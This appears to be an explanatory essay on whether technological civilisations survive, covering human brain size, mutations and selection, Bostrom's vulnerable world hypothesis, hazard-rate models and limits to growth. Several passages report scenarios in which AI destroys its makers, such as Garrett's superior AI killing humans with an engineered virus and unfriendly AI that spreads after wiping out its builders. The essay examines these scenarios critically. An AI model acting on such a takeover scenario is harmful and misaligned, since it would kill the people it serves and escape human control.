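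Civilisations that appeared recently are a bigger problem for the scenario. If civilisations appear across the Galaxy at a rate r and each stays detectable for a time D, the average number detectable at any time is rD. If one appears every million years and stays detectable for 100,000 years, the average is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance of finding none even with a perfect search. If each stays detectable for 10 million years, the average is 10 and the chance of finding none is about one in 22,000. Schroeder's species can remain starfaring for millions of years, so the scenario explains why we have found none only if such species are also rare or hard to detect.

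A civilisation's structures may outlast it. One example is a Dyson shell, a proposed set of structures around a star that would capture most of its energy. Ćirković and colleagues expect such a shell to survive long after its builders, as the pyramids have. If one civilisation per million years built a shell that lasted 100 million years, the Galaxy should contain about 100 of them. Early searches found none near the Sun. If civilisations usually build such things, this is a good reason to doubt that loss of intelligence explains the lack of evidence for other civilisations. But it isn't evidence that intelligence lasts, because a species could lose its intelligence whether or not it left ruins.

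### Have human brains shrunk since the ice age?

Researchers can test this scenario only in humans. Many anthropologists think human brains have shrunk since the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) tried to date the change using 985 skulls of humans, their ancestors and other extinct apes. They fitted a line whose slope could change at certain dates.

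Human brain volume began to fall about 3,000 years ago, and the fitted rate implies a drop of about 11% since then. Smaller bodies do not seem to explain it. People became about 5 kg lighter, which should have reduced brain volume by only 22 ml. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that people began to rely more on one another's knowledge and on group decisions, so each person needed less brain tissue. This is close to Schroeder's idea, but with other people instead of machines doing some of the thinking.

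The sample was poorly suited to dating the change. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, point out that more than half of the skulls came from the last 100 years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Complex societies also arose at different times in different places, so there was no reason to expect a single worldwide date. They replaced all the skulls from each century with one average and repeated the analysis, first for the past 300,000 years and then for the past 30,000. They found no significant change in either period and concluded that human brain size had been stable.

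Averaging also has a disadvantage, because it gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from another. DeSilva's group raised this objection in a reply, *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), but accepted that their original sample was skewed towards recent people. With revised data, they found an average of 1,458 cc for 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the end of the ice age, compared with about 1,304 cc for recent people, or 1,328 cc after weighting by where people live today. They also cited a study of more than 14,000 skulls that found a fall of 100 to 150 ml, mostly in the last 3,000 years.

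A moderate fall since the ice age therefore seems likely, but its date is much less certain. The surviving ancient skulls are not a random sample, which may explain part of the difference.

The cause of the decrease in human brain size is also unclear. The mathematical model in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* produces a small decrease of about 20 g, but it starts about 180,000 years ago, long before farming or writing. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that *Homo sapiens* had an average brain volume of about 1,500 ml well after the species had begun to think in symbols, and treats the later decrease as a reason not to equate brain size with intelligence. There is no evidence that people became worse at solving new problems as their brains shrank.

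### Are harmful mutations building up?

Scientific American's *Homo (Sans) Sapiens* describes the geneticist Gerald Crabtree's 2012 argument that human intelligence has been declining for thousands of years. Crabtree estimates that our intellectual and emotional abilities depend on 2,000 to 5,000 genes, any of which a mutation can damage. Hunter-gatherers who made a serious mistake in finding food or shelter probably died, along with their children. In larger, more supportive societies, such mistakes are rarely fatal, so the mutations accumulate. Crabtree would bet that an average citizen of Athens from 1000 BC would be among the brightest people we know.

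In *The decline in intelligence?*, Collins (2012) accepts that many genes affect intelligence but doubts that selection became so weak. Medieval farmers had little protection from hardship beyond the family support that hunter-gatherers also had. People also compete for partners, and Collins cites historical data in which the rich had twice as many children as the poor. He assumes, but does not demonstrate, that intelligence helped people become rich. If it did, selection could have favoured intelligence long after hunting stopped being important. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar told Scientific American that brains grew mainly to deal with social life, which is at least as complicated now as it ever was.

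How much intelligence is lost over long periods depends heavily on how strongly selection removes harmful mutations. Collins reports Crabtree's estimate that the average person has gained at least two such mutations in 3,000 years, or about 100 generations. Suppose the number is two and each lowers intelligence by 0.01 standard deviations. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The loss would be only 0.02 standard deviations in 3,000 years, but 6.7 in a million years if selection removed none of the mutations.

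If each mutation reduces its carrier's number of children by a fraction s, it lasts for about 1/s generations before selection removes it. New mutations arrive at 0.02 per generation, so the average number per person settles at 0.02/s:

| Reduction in children per mutation | Mutations per person in the long run | Total loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.02 standard deviations |
| 0.1% | 20 | 0.2 standard deviations |
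| 0.01% | 200 | 2 standard deviations |
| None | No limit | No limit |

So we do not need the "extreme selection" that Crabtree thinks we do. A mutation that reduces its carriers' average number of children by one in a thousand would disappear fast enough to keep the total loss small. If selection became a hundred times weaker, the loss would eventually be serious, but it would take about 100,000 generations to approach its limit. That is far longer than civilisation has existed, though not long in evolutionary terms.

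Older fathers pass on more new mutations, so studying their children is one way to test whether such mutations noticeably lower intelligence. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* raises doubts about any substantial effect.

Crabtree proposed comparing genomes from different times in the past 5,000 years. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, using DNA from 15,836 ancient people. They calculated polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Over 10,000 years, the score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. The researchers found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

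These results are evidence against a general decline since farming began, but they don't show that people became more intelligent. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody took tests or went to school for most of this period, so selection must have acted on other traits. Many of the same variants also affect diabetes risk, for example. Polygenic scores also mostly reflect variants common enough to study in living people, while Crabtree is concerned with the many rare mutations that each damage one gene.

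### Who has more children today?

Selection may have changed direction recently. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) studied 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. The women averaged 2.84 children and the men 2.73. Women whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

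Each parent passes on half of their genes, so we can estimate the change per generation as

0.084/(2 × 2.84) + 0.054/(2 × 2.73) ≈ 0.025 standard deviations.

That is about 0.009 per decade. People with high scores also had children later, which slows their contribution to the population, and accounting for this raises the estimated fall to 0.010 per decade. Kong and colleagues think the full genetic contribution to education, most of which the score misses, could be falling two to three times as fast.

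Early births account for the whole difference in the number of children. If we leave out children born to women aged 21 or under and to men aged 22 or under, people with high scores had as many children as everyone else. A change in when people start families could therefore weaken or remove this selection within a generation.

A British study found changes of a similar size. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people. Several average scores rose or fell by about 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Emigration, or differences in who joined the study, could have caused some of these changes.

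To look for selection directly, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui divided each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year, then measured how this ratio varied with the person's score. Suppose half a population scores +1 and has 1.9 children each, while the other half scores −1 and has 2.1. The ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, so the slope is −0.05, and the next generation's average score should be 0.05 lower.

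The direction of selection varies from place to place. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* describes a study in which Swedish men born between 1951 and 1967 had more children if they had done well on the army's cognitive tests. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women.

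These studies don't support the idea that technology removes all differences in fitness. Far fewer children die because of modern medicine, but people still differ in how many children they have and when. Selection can therefore continue in a rich society, and it need not favour the traits that keep the society working.

### Why education scores do not measure intelligence

How long someone stays at school depends on health, personality, family income and the schools available, as well as on intelligence. The Icelandic score explained only 3.74% of the variation in education. People with high scores also tended to smoke less and weigh less, so the score reflects more than problem-solving ability.

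It also reflects how parents bring up their children. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* examined 1,095 families with genetic data on both parents and a child. Children with an education score one standard deviation higher did 0.34 standard deviations better at school at age 16. Adjusting for the parents' scores reduced the difference to 0.22. The other 0.12 may come from the homes that parents with high scores provide, or from people choosing partners similar to themselves.

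The fall of 0.010 in the Icelandic score over a decade corresponds to about two and a half fewer days of schooling per person. The effect is small because the score explains only 3.74% of the variation in education, which is a correlation of 0.19. If the full genetic contribution is falling three times as fast, the loss is about three weeks. If the government built another college, average education in Iceland could rise by much more than three weeks.

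### Culture changes faster than genes

Average scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries during the 20th century, a change known as the Flynn effect. The usual estimate is about three points, or 0.2 standard deviations, per decade. That is 20 times the fall in the Icelandic genetic score, measured in standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation in the genetic score also predicts a difference of much less than one standard deviation in intelligence test performance.

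Genes can't have changed fast enough to cause the Flynn effect. Crabtree attributes it to less lead in petrol and paint, iodine in salt, and more practice at taking tests. If so, test scores could rise even while the genetic contribution to ability was slowly falling. The gains may end, since some Scandinavian countries have reported that scores stopped rising or began to fall.

The genetic trend in Iceland is also too fast to have lasted long. At 0.010 standard deviations per decade, the score would fall by ten standard deviations in 10,000 years, whereas Akbari and colleagues found that the score for schooling rose by less than one over a similar period. The two scores are not exactly the same, but the difference is large enough to show that we can't project a trend from a century of births over thousands of years. People also have time to respond. Even at three times the measured rate,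 the genetic contribution to education would take more than 300 years to fall by one standard deviation, and family life, schools and medicine have changed greatly in much less time.

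## Does technological intelligence tend to destroy itself?

A civilisation could destroy itself long before evolution had time to reduce its intelligence. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and by 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. That took about two generations, whereas harmful mutations would probably need thousands to do serious damage.

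The worry is that intelligence produces dangers faster than it produces the means to control them. A small group can invent a weapon, but controlling it may require every government to cooperate. People also can't design a safeguard until they understand the danger, and by then the technology may have spread.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent things. Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

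Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery, and only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, about 800 people today would have both the desire and the means. Banning the research would not help for long, since physicists elsewhere would make the same discovery.

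Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people and governments have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

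Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and easy to use that a few malicious people are enough | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first wins |
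| 2b | Very many people have reasons to do something slightly harmful | Global warming of 15 to 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Greater intelligence would help with some of these more than others. Better calculations might reveal a hidden danger. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Two governments that each fear a first strike, however, may both be reasoning correctly. They need a way to make and keep an agreement, which greater intelligence doesn't necessarily provide.

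Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, it does not imply extinction, because he counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or more than halves the world's economic output for over a decade. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live. Technological intelligence could therefore survive many events that Bostrom would call devastating.

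The world could also escape the danger. Bostrom mainly proposes extremely effective policing and global governance, though both could do great harm. A new defence may also end a period of vulnerability.

### Does artificial intelligence end most civilisations?

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that artificial intelligence endangers every technological civilisation and may be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from giving rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Bailey had raised the same possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?* (2023).

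Garrett warns that rival groups may use AI in weapons, and that its rapid decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. He also warns that a later AI, far more capable than its makers, might regard them as a waste of energy and space and kill them with an engineered virus. Living on several planets would give a civilisation some protection, but Garrett thinks AI could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while self-sustaining settlements on other planets may take centuries. He concludes that a civilisation typically remains detectable by radio for only 100 to 200 years.

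This figure comes from comparing the speed of two technologies in one civilisation, which still exists. Nobody has observed a civilisation that AI destroyed. Garrett also compares the figure with the lack of signals from space, using the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which detectable civilisations arise by their average lifetime L in years. With optimistic values for the origin of life, intelligence and technology, the number in the Galaxy at any time is

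N ≈ 0.01 × L.

If civilisations last 100 to 200 years, there would be only one or two, so it is unsurprising that we have found none. But if they last 10,000 years, there would still be only 100 among some 100 billion stars, and Garrett himself notes that the most sensitive radio telescopes see very little of the sky at once, so we could easily have missed them. If life or intelligence is much rarer than the optimistic values imply, we would expect to find none even if civilisations lasted for millions of years.

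L is also an average, so a few long-lived civilisations can dominate it. If one civilisation in 1,000 lasted a billion years, L would be at least a million years, however quickly the others died. For L to be 200 years, fewer than one in five million could last a billion years. Garrett's argument is therefore much more plausible as a warning about what could happen to a civilisation than as an estimate of what happens to nearly all of them.

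### How fast must the danger fall?

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a civilisation ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate at time s is h(s), the chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. A civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this total stays finite even over an infinite period.

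Even a small constant risk makes very long survival almost impossible. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives the example of a civilisation in which a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one in a billion chance of doing so in any given year. The combined risk is 0.1% a year. At that rate, half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000 years.

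The following table starts with the same hazard of 0.1% a year and compares four ways it could develop:

| Hazard rate | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
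| Halves every century until it reaches one in a million a year | 87% | 86% | 32% | 0 |
| Halves every century without limit | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

In the last row, the total hazard over all time is only 0.001 × 100/ln 2, or about 0.144, so the chance of survival is exp(−0.144), or about 87%. This assumes the hazard declines smoothly. If it stayed level for each century and then halved, the figure would be 82%. In the second row, the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that its total grows without limit.

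We don't know which row applies to us, and this matters more than the exact starting hazard. Suppose there is a 90% chance the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and a 10% chance it halves every century. The overall chance of lasting 10,000 years is then almost 9%, and nearly all of that comes from the case where the hazard falls.

### What our survival so far tells us

Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) concludes that this risk is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At one in 87,000, it would be about one in ten.

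The genus *Homo* has lasted about 2 million years, which lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000. But most species of *Homo* died out during that time, so this is better evidence about the genus than about any one species.

An observer selection effect could make the past look safer than it was, because only a species that survived can study its own history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this effect and found that if the ability to do science arises by chance at a constant rate, however low, the limits on extinction risk change by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early, and so would have a short past. Our long past is therefore evidence against such a world.

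The correction would be much larger if science always took about 200,000 years to develop. The researchers find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before this became common elsewhere.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. We can't use our ancestors' survival to estimate the risk from engineered viruses, because nobody could make them then. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. By his estimate, if only one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the risk that year would have been at least one in 3,000, more than four times the one-in-14,000 limit.

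Our record with new technologies is too short to be reassuring. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years. A civilisation with a constant 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year would survive that long 92% of the time, and one with a 1% chance each year would survive 45% of the time.

### Will the danger fall?

Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a dangerous period after they acquire powerful technology, and that those which learn to control it become much safer. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and criticises it in *High risk, low reward*. His target is people who think the present risk is very high, such as Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. (This includes permanent damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction.)

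If the risk is that high, it has to fall soon for civilization to last. At 20% a century, the chance of surviving is 64% over two centuries, 11% over ten, and about one in 70,000 over fifty. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the fifty-century chance only to one in 56,000. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that ignoring the background risk that remains is a common mistake.

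Thorstad also points out that people usually think risk is high now because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He examines three reasons to expect it to fall instead.

One way the risk could fall is that humanity becomes wiser. Ord hopes for more patience and unity, among other virtues. Thorstad replies that unity would have a limited effect, because a government that cared about everyone would have only 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China. He doubts that this difference could reduce the risk as much as the hypothesis requires.

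Another reason is that richer societies may spend more on safety. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk at time t is

δₜ = δ × Cₜ^ε × Hₜ^(−β),

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety measures, and δ, ε and β are constants. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. If ε and β are both 1, consumption grows by 1% a year and safety output by 2%, then risk falls by about 1% a year and halves roughly every 70 years. That would be fast enough for indefinite survival. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the result depends mainly on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast enough.

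Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for falling risk, but raises several objections. The dangers that worry people most come from new technology rather than from consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that society divides its resources in the best possible way, but each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

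The third reason is that people may settle other planets. This would greatly reduce the danger from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad thinks a hostile superintelligence, or a group able to kill everyone on Earth, would probably be able to reach Mars too. Settlements around different stars might have years of warning, since nothing travels faster than light, but they probably won't exist for many millennia.

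Thorstad's objections show that these arguments are incomplete, but they don't show that risk will stay high. He also leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single authority to manage the risks. And if the present is less dangerous, risk doesn't have to fall as quickly. At a constant risk of 2% a century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is 36%.

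Much also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from acquiring it. If each dangerous invention carries a one-time 2% risk of destroying a civilisation before people learn to control it, a civilisation that makes ten such inventions has an 82% chance of surviving them all. If dangerous inventions never run out, and each is as risky as the last, the civilisation will eventually fail. Its long-term chances therefore depend on how many dangerous inventions remain (the dark balls left in Bostrom's urn), which nobody knows.

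### Would self-destruction explain the silent sky?

Self-destruction can explain the silence only if it happens to nearly every civilisation. If 1,000 civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy and each had an independent 1% chance of surviving and spreading, the chance that none did is about one in 23,000. If only ten have arisen, the chance is 90%, but then the silence is mainly due to their rarity.

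Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, argues that asteroids and volcanoes are poor explanations for why we see no other civilisations, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Collapse followed by recovery is also not enough, since a civilisation that failed a thousand times before it succeeded could still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago. He thinks the best candidate is a technology that virtually every civilisation discovers and almost none survives.

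Hanson (2010) shows in *Beware future filters* that even a small part of the filter would be severe. We can see more than 10²⁰ stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so he takes the chance per star to be below about one in 10²⁰. If 10% of this filter, on a logarithmic scale, still lies ahead of us, our chance of spreading through space is below one in 10², or 1%. But we can't tell from the lack of visible civilisations whether any of the filter lies ahead.

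*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") describes a further problem with AI as an explanation. Machines that destroyed their makers might spread through space themselves, and we would then expect to see them. Garrett accepts that machines would be especially well suited to space travel. If the machines survived, intelligence would outlast the biological species that built them, though they might not share their makers' values.

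The journey need not take much energy either. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a large power station produces in roughly half a day. Ivliev concludes that civilisations must usually fail before they have machines that can maintain and extend an industry in space. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly argues that a filter after the invention of self-copying probes would not explain the silence.

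AI could still explain the silence if it nearly always destroyed civilisation before machines could keep running without people. Garrett suggests that a war might destroy both civilisation and the machines. The machines would have to be dangerous enough to cause the war but unable to run mines and factories afterwards. That could easily happen once, but it would have to happen almost every time. The period when machines are dangerous but still depend on people may also be short, since Ivliev notes that companies are already planning large numbers of data centres in orbit.

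Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues instead that intelligent species invent contraception, have too few children and die out, and that their machines then stop working because they are only tools. Dougan infers from the lack of any sign of other civilizations that machines will not become conscious. But a machine might be able to copy and repair itself without being conscious, so this lack of signs is not evidence about consciousness in particular. For a species to die out this way, birth rates would also have to stay too low in every group until nobody was left, even though groups with more children would make up a growing share of the population.

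In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American), Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that machines might last for billions of years without wanting to expand. If so, technological intelligence would not have destroyed itself, and we would need to explain why none of the machines spread.

The silence is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. If a probe found fossils on Mars of complex animals that had evolved independently of life on Earth, the early steps towards intelligence would look much easier, and self-destruction would become a more likely explanation for the silence. This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless.

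## Would an advanced civilisation stop expanding?

A civilisation that stopped expanding could survive with its intelligence intact without our detecting it. Exponential growth in its energy use has to stop eventually, because at 2% a year, energy use multiplies about 400 million times in 1,000 years, a very short time in the history of a planet. But a civilisation whose energy use has levelled off can still send out ships, so it would not necessarily stop expanding in space.

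### How soon exponential growth must end

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by whether they use all the power available to a planet (Type I), a star (Type II) or a galaxy (Type III). Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, put humanity's energy use at about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. Starting from there, steady growth would reach Kardashev's levels after the following times:

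| Level | Joules a year | At 2% growth | At 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I (planet) | 3 × 10²³ | 310 years | 620 years |
| Type II (star) | 3 × 10³³ | 1,480 years | 2,940 years |
| Type III (galaxy) | 3 × 10⁴³ | 2,640 years | 5,250 years |

Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no civilisation could meet the schedule in the last row. Moore (2011) made a similar calculation and thought such growth unlikely without cheap faster-than-light travel.

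Even at the speed of light, expansion would soon be too slow to keep up with steady population growth. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, describe an argument by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. If a population grows at a rate γ, the volume of space it occupies must also grow at γ to keep its planets from becoming more crowded. The radius r of that volume must then increase by γr/3 a year, which exceeds the speed of light, c, once r is more than 3c/γ. At 2% annual growth the limit is 150 light-years, and the civilisation reaches it after about 500 years.

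A better source of energy would not delay the end of growth for long. If engineers could turn the Sun's entire mass into energy, energy use growing at 2% a year would use it all up in about 2,900 years. Dutil and Dumas (2009), in *Sustainability*, conclude that exponential growth can't last long even if we ignore many of the laws of physics.

Heat becomes a problem much earlier. Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, whatever its source. Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% annual growth in energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1,000 years. A civilisation could respond by using less energy or by moving its industry into space, so this limit could discourage or encourage expansion.

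Kardashev's scale is often taken to mean that energy use and territory grow together. Haqq-Misra and colleagues separate them, using ten scenarios for humanity in 1,000 years' time. In one, people use about three times as much energy as today but can collect resources from the whole solar system. In another, they stay on Earth and use a twentieth as much. The most energy-hungry scenario, with 1% annual growth, has people using 17,000 times as much as today. That is still only about one part in 200 million of what the researchers' formula allows for a region of that size:

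E_max ≈ 10^13.4 × R^1.5

where R is the region's radius in metres and E_max is in joules a year. Researchers invented these scenarios, and all ten assume that people are still recognisably human, so they are not evidence of what civilisations usually do. But they are consistent, and they show that territory can grow enormously while energy use hardly changes.

A civilisation that never increased its energy use could also keep launching small probes like the one in the previous section.

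### The sustainability solution

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that we see no aliens because growth has limits. The argument that aliens should already be here usually assumes that they would spread exponentially, as humans seem to have spread over the Earth. But a population that uses resources faster than nature replaces them eventually has to slow down or collapse. The paper's examples include Easter Island, where the loss of resources may have caused a large fall in population, and the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who are as intelligent as anyone else but whose numbers do not grow exponentially.

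On this view, a civilisation may always have grown slowly, may have switched to slow growth in time, or may have grown quickly and collapsed. The silence is evidence only against civilisations that keep growing quickly. Intelligence survives in the first two cases. It may also survive a collapse, since a smaller population could live on, though perhaps without the technology to send signals.

But expansion would have to be extremely slow to avoid filling the Galaxy. Suppose that each settled world founds one new settlement every million years. The number of settled worlds would then double every million years, a growth rate of only 0.00007% a year. After 37 doublings, or 37 million years, there would be more than 100 billion of them. Long journeys would slow the later stages, but the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, which leaves plenty of time.

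*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) makes a related objection. Supporters of the sustainability solution need to explain why fast growth would always end in collapse, given that the collapse of many civilisations on Earth has not permanently stopped human growth. They also need to explain why the same cause would prevent a galaxy full of separate, sustainable colonies. A shortage of resources on each planet would not prevent such colonies, because a population that stops growing when its planet is full can still settle another one.

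### Burnout or a change of aims

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give a more specific reason for growth to stop. They start from work by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than a city's population. Each is proportional to N^β, where N is the population and β is typically about 1.2. At that value, a city with twice as many people has about 2.3 times as much of each, or 15% more per person. Bettencourt's group attributes this to the greater number of social contacts in larger cities.

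Their equation for a city's growth is

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N.

Here Y₀N^β is the flow of resources, R is what it takes to maintain one person and E is what it takes to add one. If β is 1, growth is exponential. If β is greater than 1 and resources exceed maintenance at the start, growth keeps getting faster, and the population becomes infinite at a definite date. We can see this most easily by leaving out maintenance. If the growth rate is g at the start, the solution is

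N(t) = N(0) / [1 − (β − 1)gt]^(1/(β − 1)),

which becomes infinite at t = 1/((β − 1)g). With β = 1.2 and g = 2% a year, that is 250 years:

| Years | Population multiplies by, if β = 1 | If β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 12 | 32 |
| 200 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 240 | 122 | 9.8 million |
| 250 | 148 | Infinite |

A real city would run out of resources first and shrink or collapse, unless an innovation changed the numbers in the equation and started a new cycle. Cycles get shorter as the population grows, because the length of each one is roughly proportional to 1/N^(β − 1), where N is the population at its start. With β = 1.2, a cycle that starts with 32 times as many people lasts half as long. Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one giant city. If so, civilisation as a whole would need innovations at ever shorter intervals, and would collapse when one came too late.

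They add that if β is between 1 and 2, the total length of the cycles is infinite, so a civilisation that never missed an innovation could last forever. This is true if each cycle adds the same number of people. If each cycle instead multiplies the population by the same factor, the total is finite for any β above 1. For example, cycles of 250, 125, 62.5 years and so on add up to only 500 years.

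Wong and Bartlett also describe a way to avoid burnout, which they call homeostatic awakening. A civilisation that realises in time where it is heading might choose to stop growing and keep its conditions steady, as a body keeps its temperature steady. They cite three encouraging examples: the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the reduction in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the 1982 moratorium on whaling. These are good examples of foresight, but in each case people restricted one harmful activity while the world economy kept growing.

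The weakest part of the argument is the growth equation. It predicts that population growth should speed up as the world becomes larger and more connected, but Haqq-Misra and Baum had already noted that population growth was slowing. People in large cities may earn more and file more patents without having more children. Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that they assume the equation is right, applies to a connected planet and would also apply to aliens.

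Intelligence could survive burnout. Wong and Bartlett expect some people to survive and perhaps build cities again, then repeat the cycle. An awakening would keep the civilisation and its intelligence but change its aims. It is less clear why an awakening would stop the civilisation from settling other stars. A society that cared most about lasting a long time might want a second home in case of disaster.

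They also suggest that growth could end by accident if virtual worlds absorbed nearly everyone's attention. The machines and stored information might then last without growing forever, but people could lose their abilities if machines did most of the thinking.

### Slow diffusion

A civilisation that never stopped expanding might still be too slow to have reached us. Newman and Sagan model settlement in the same way as biologists model the spread of muskrats across central Europe after 1905. In one dimension, their main equation is

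∂p/∂t = γp(1 − p/pₛ) + ∂/∂x[D(p/pₛ)ⁿ ∂p/∂x].

The population density is p, and pₛ is the highest density that the local planets can support. The first term makes the population grow at a rate γ when p is low and level off as p approaches pₛ. The second term describes people moving from crowded places to emptier ones. D sets how fast they move, and if n is above zero, they move more readily where the density is higher.

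The solution settles into a wave of colonisation that moves at a steady speed

v = a√(Dγ),

where a is 2 if n = 0, about 0.71 if n = 1 and about 0.45 if n = 2. Because of the square root, sending out 100 times as many people makes the wave only ten times faster.

Newman and Sagan prefer a growth rate of 0.01% a year, a distance of about 10 light-years between habitable systems, and emigration by one person in 100 million each year. On a planet with the Earth's present population, that is about 8,000 emigrants a century. With these values, the wave of colonisation advances only about 3 light-years in a million years. The nearest colonising civilisation would need to have lasted more than about 30 million years to reach the Earth. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) reports that Newman and Sagan later gave a figure of 3 million years.

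The wave is slow partly because only worlds near its edge send out settlers. Further in, neighbouring worlds are equally full, so there is no net movement between them. Newman and Sagan also think crowded inner worlds would need their resources at home. In an earlier model by Eric Jones, every full world sent out colonists, and the wave moved at about a tenth of the ships' speed.

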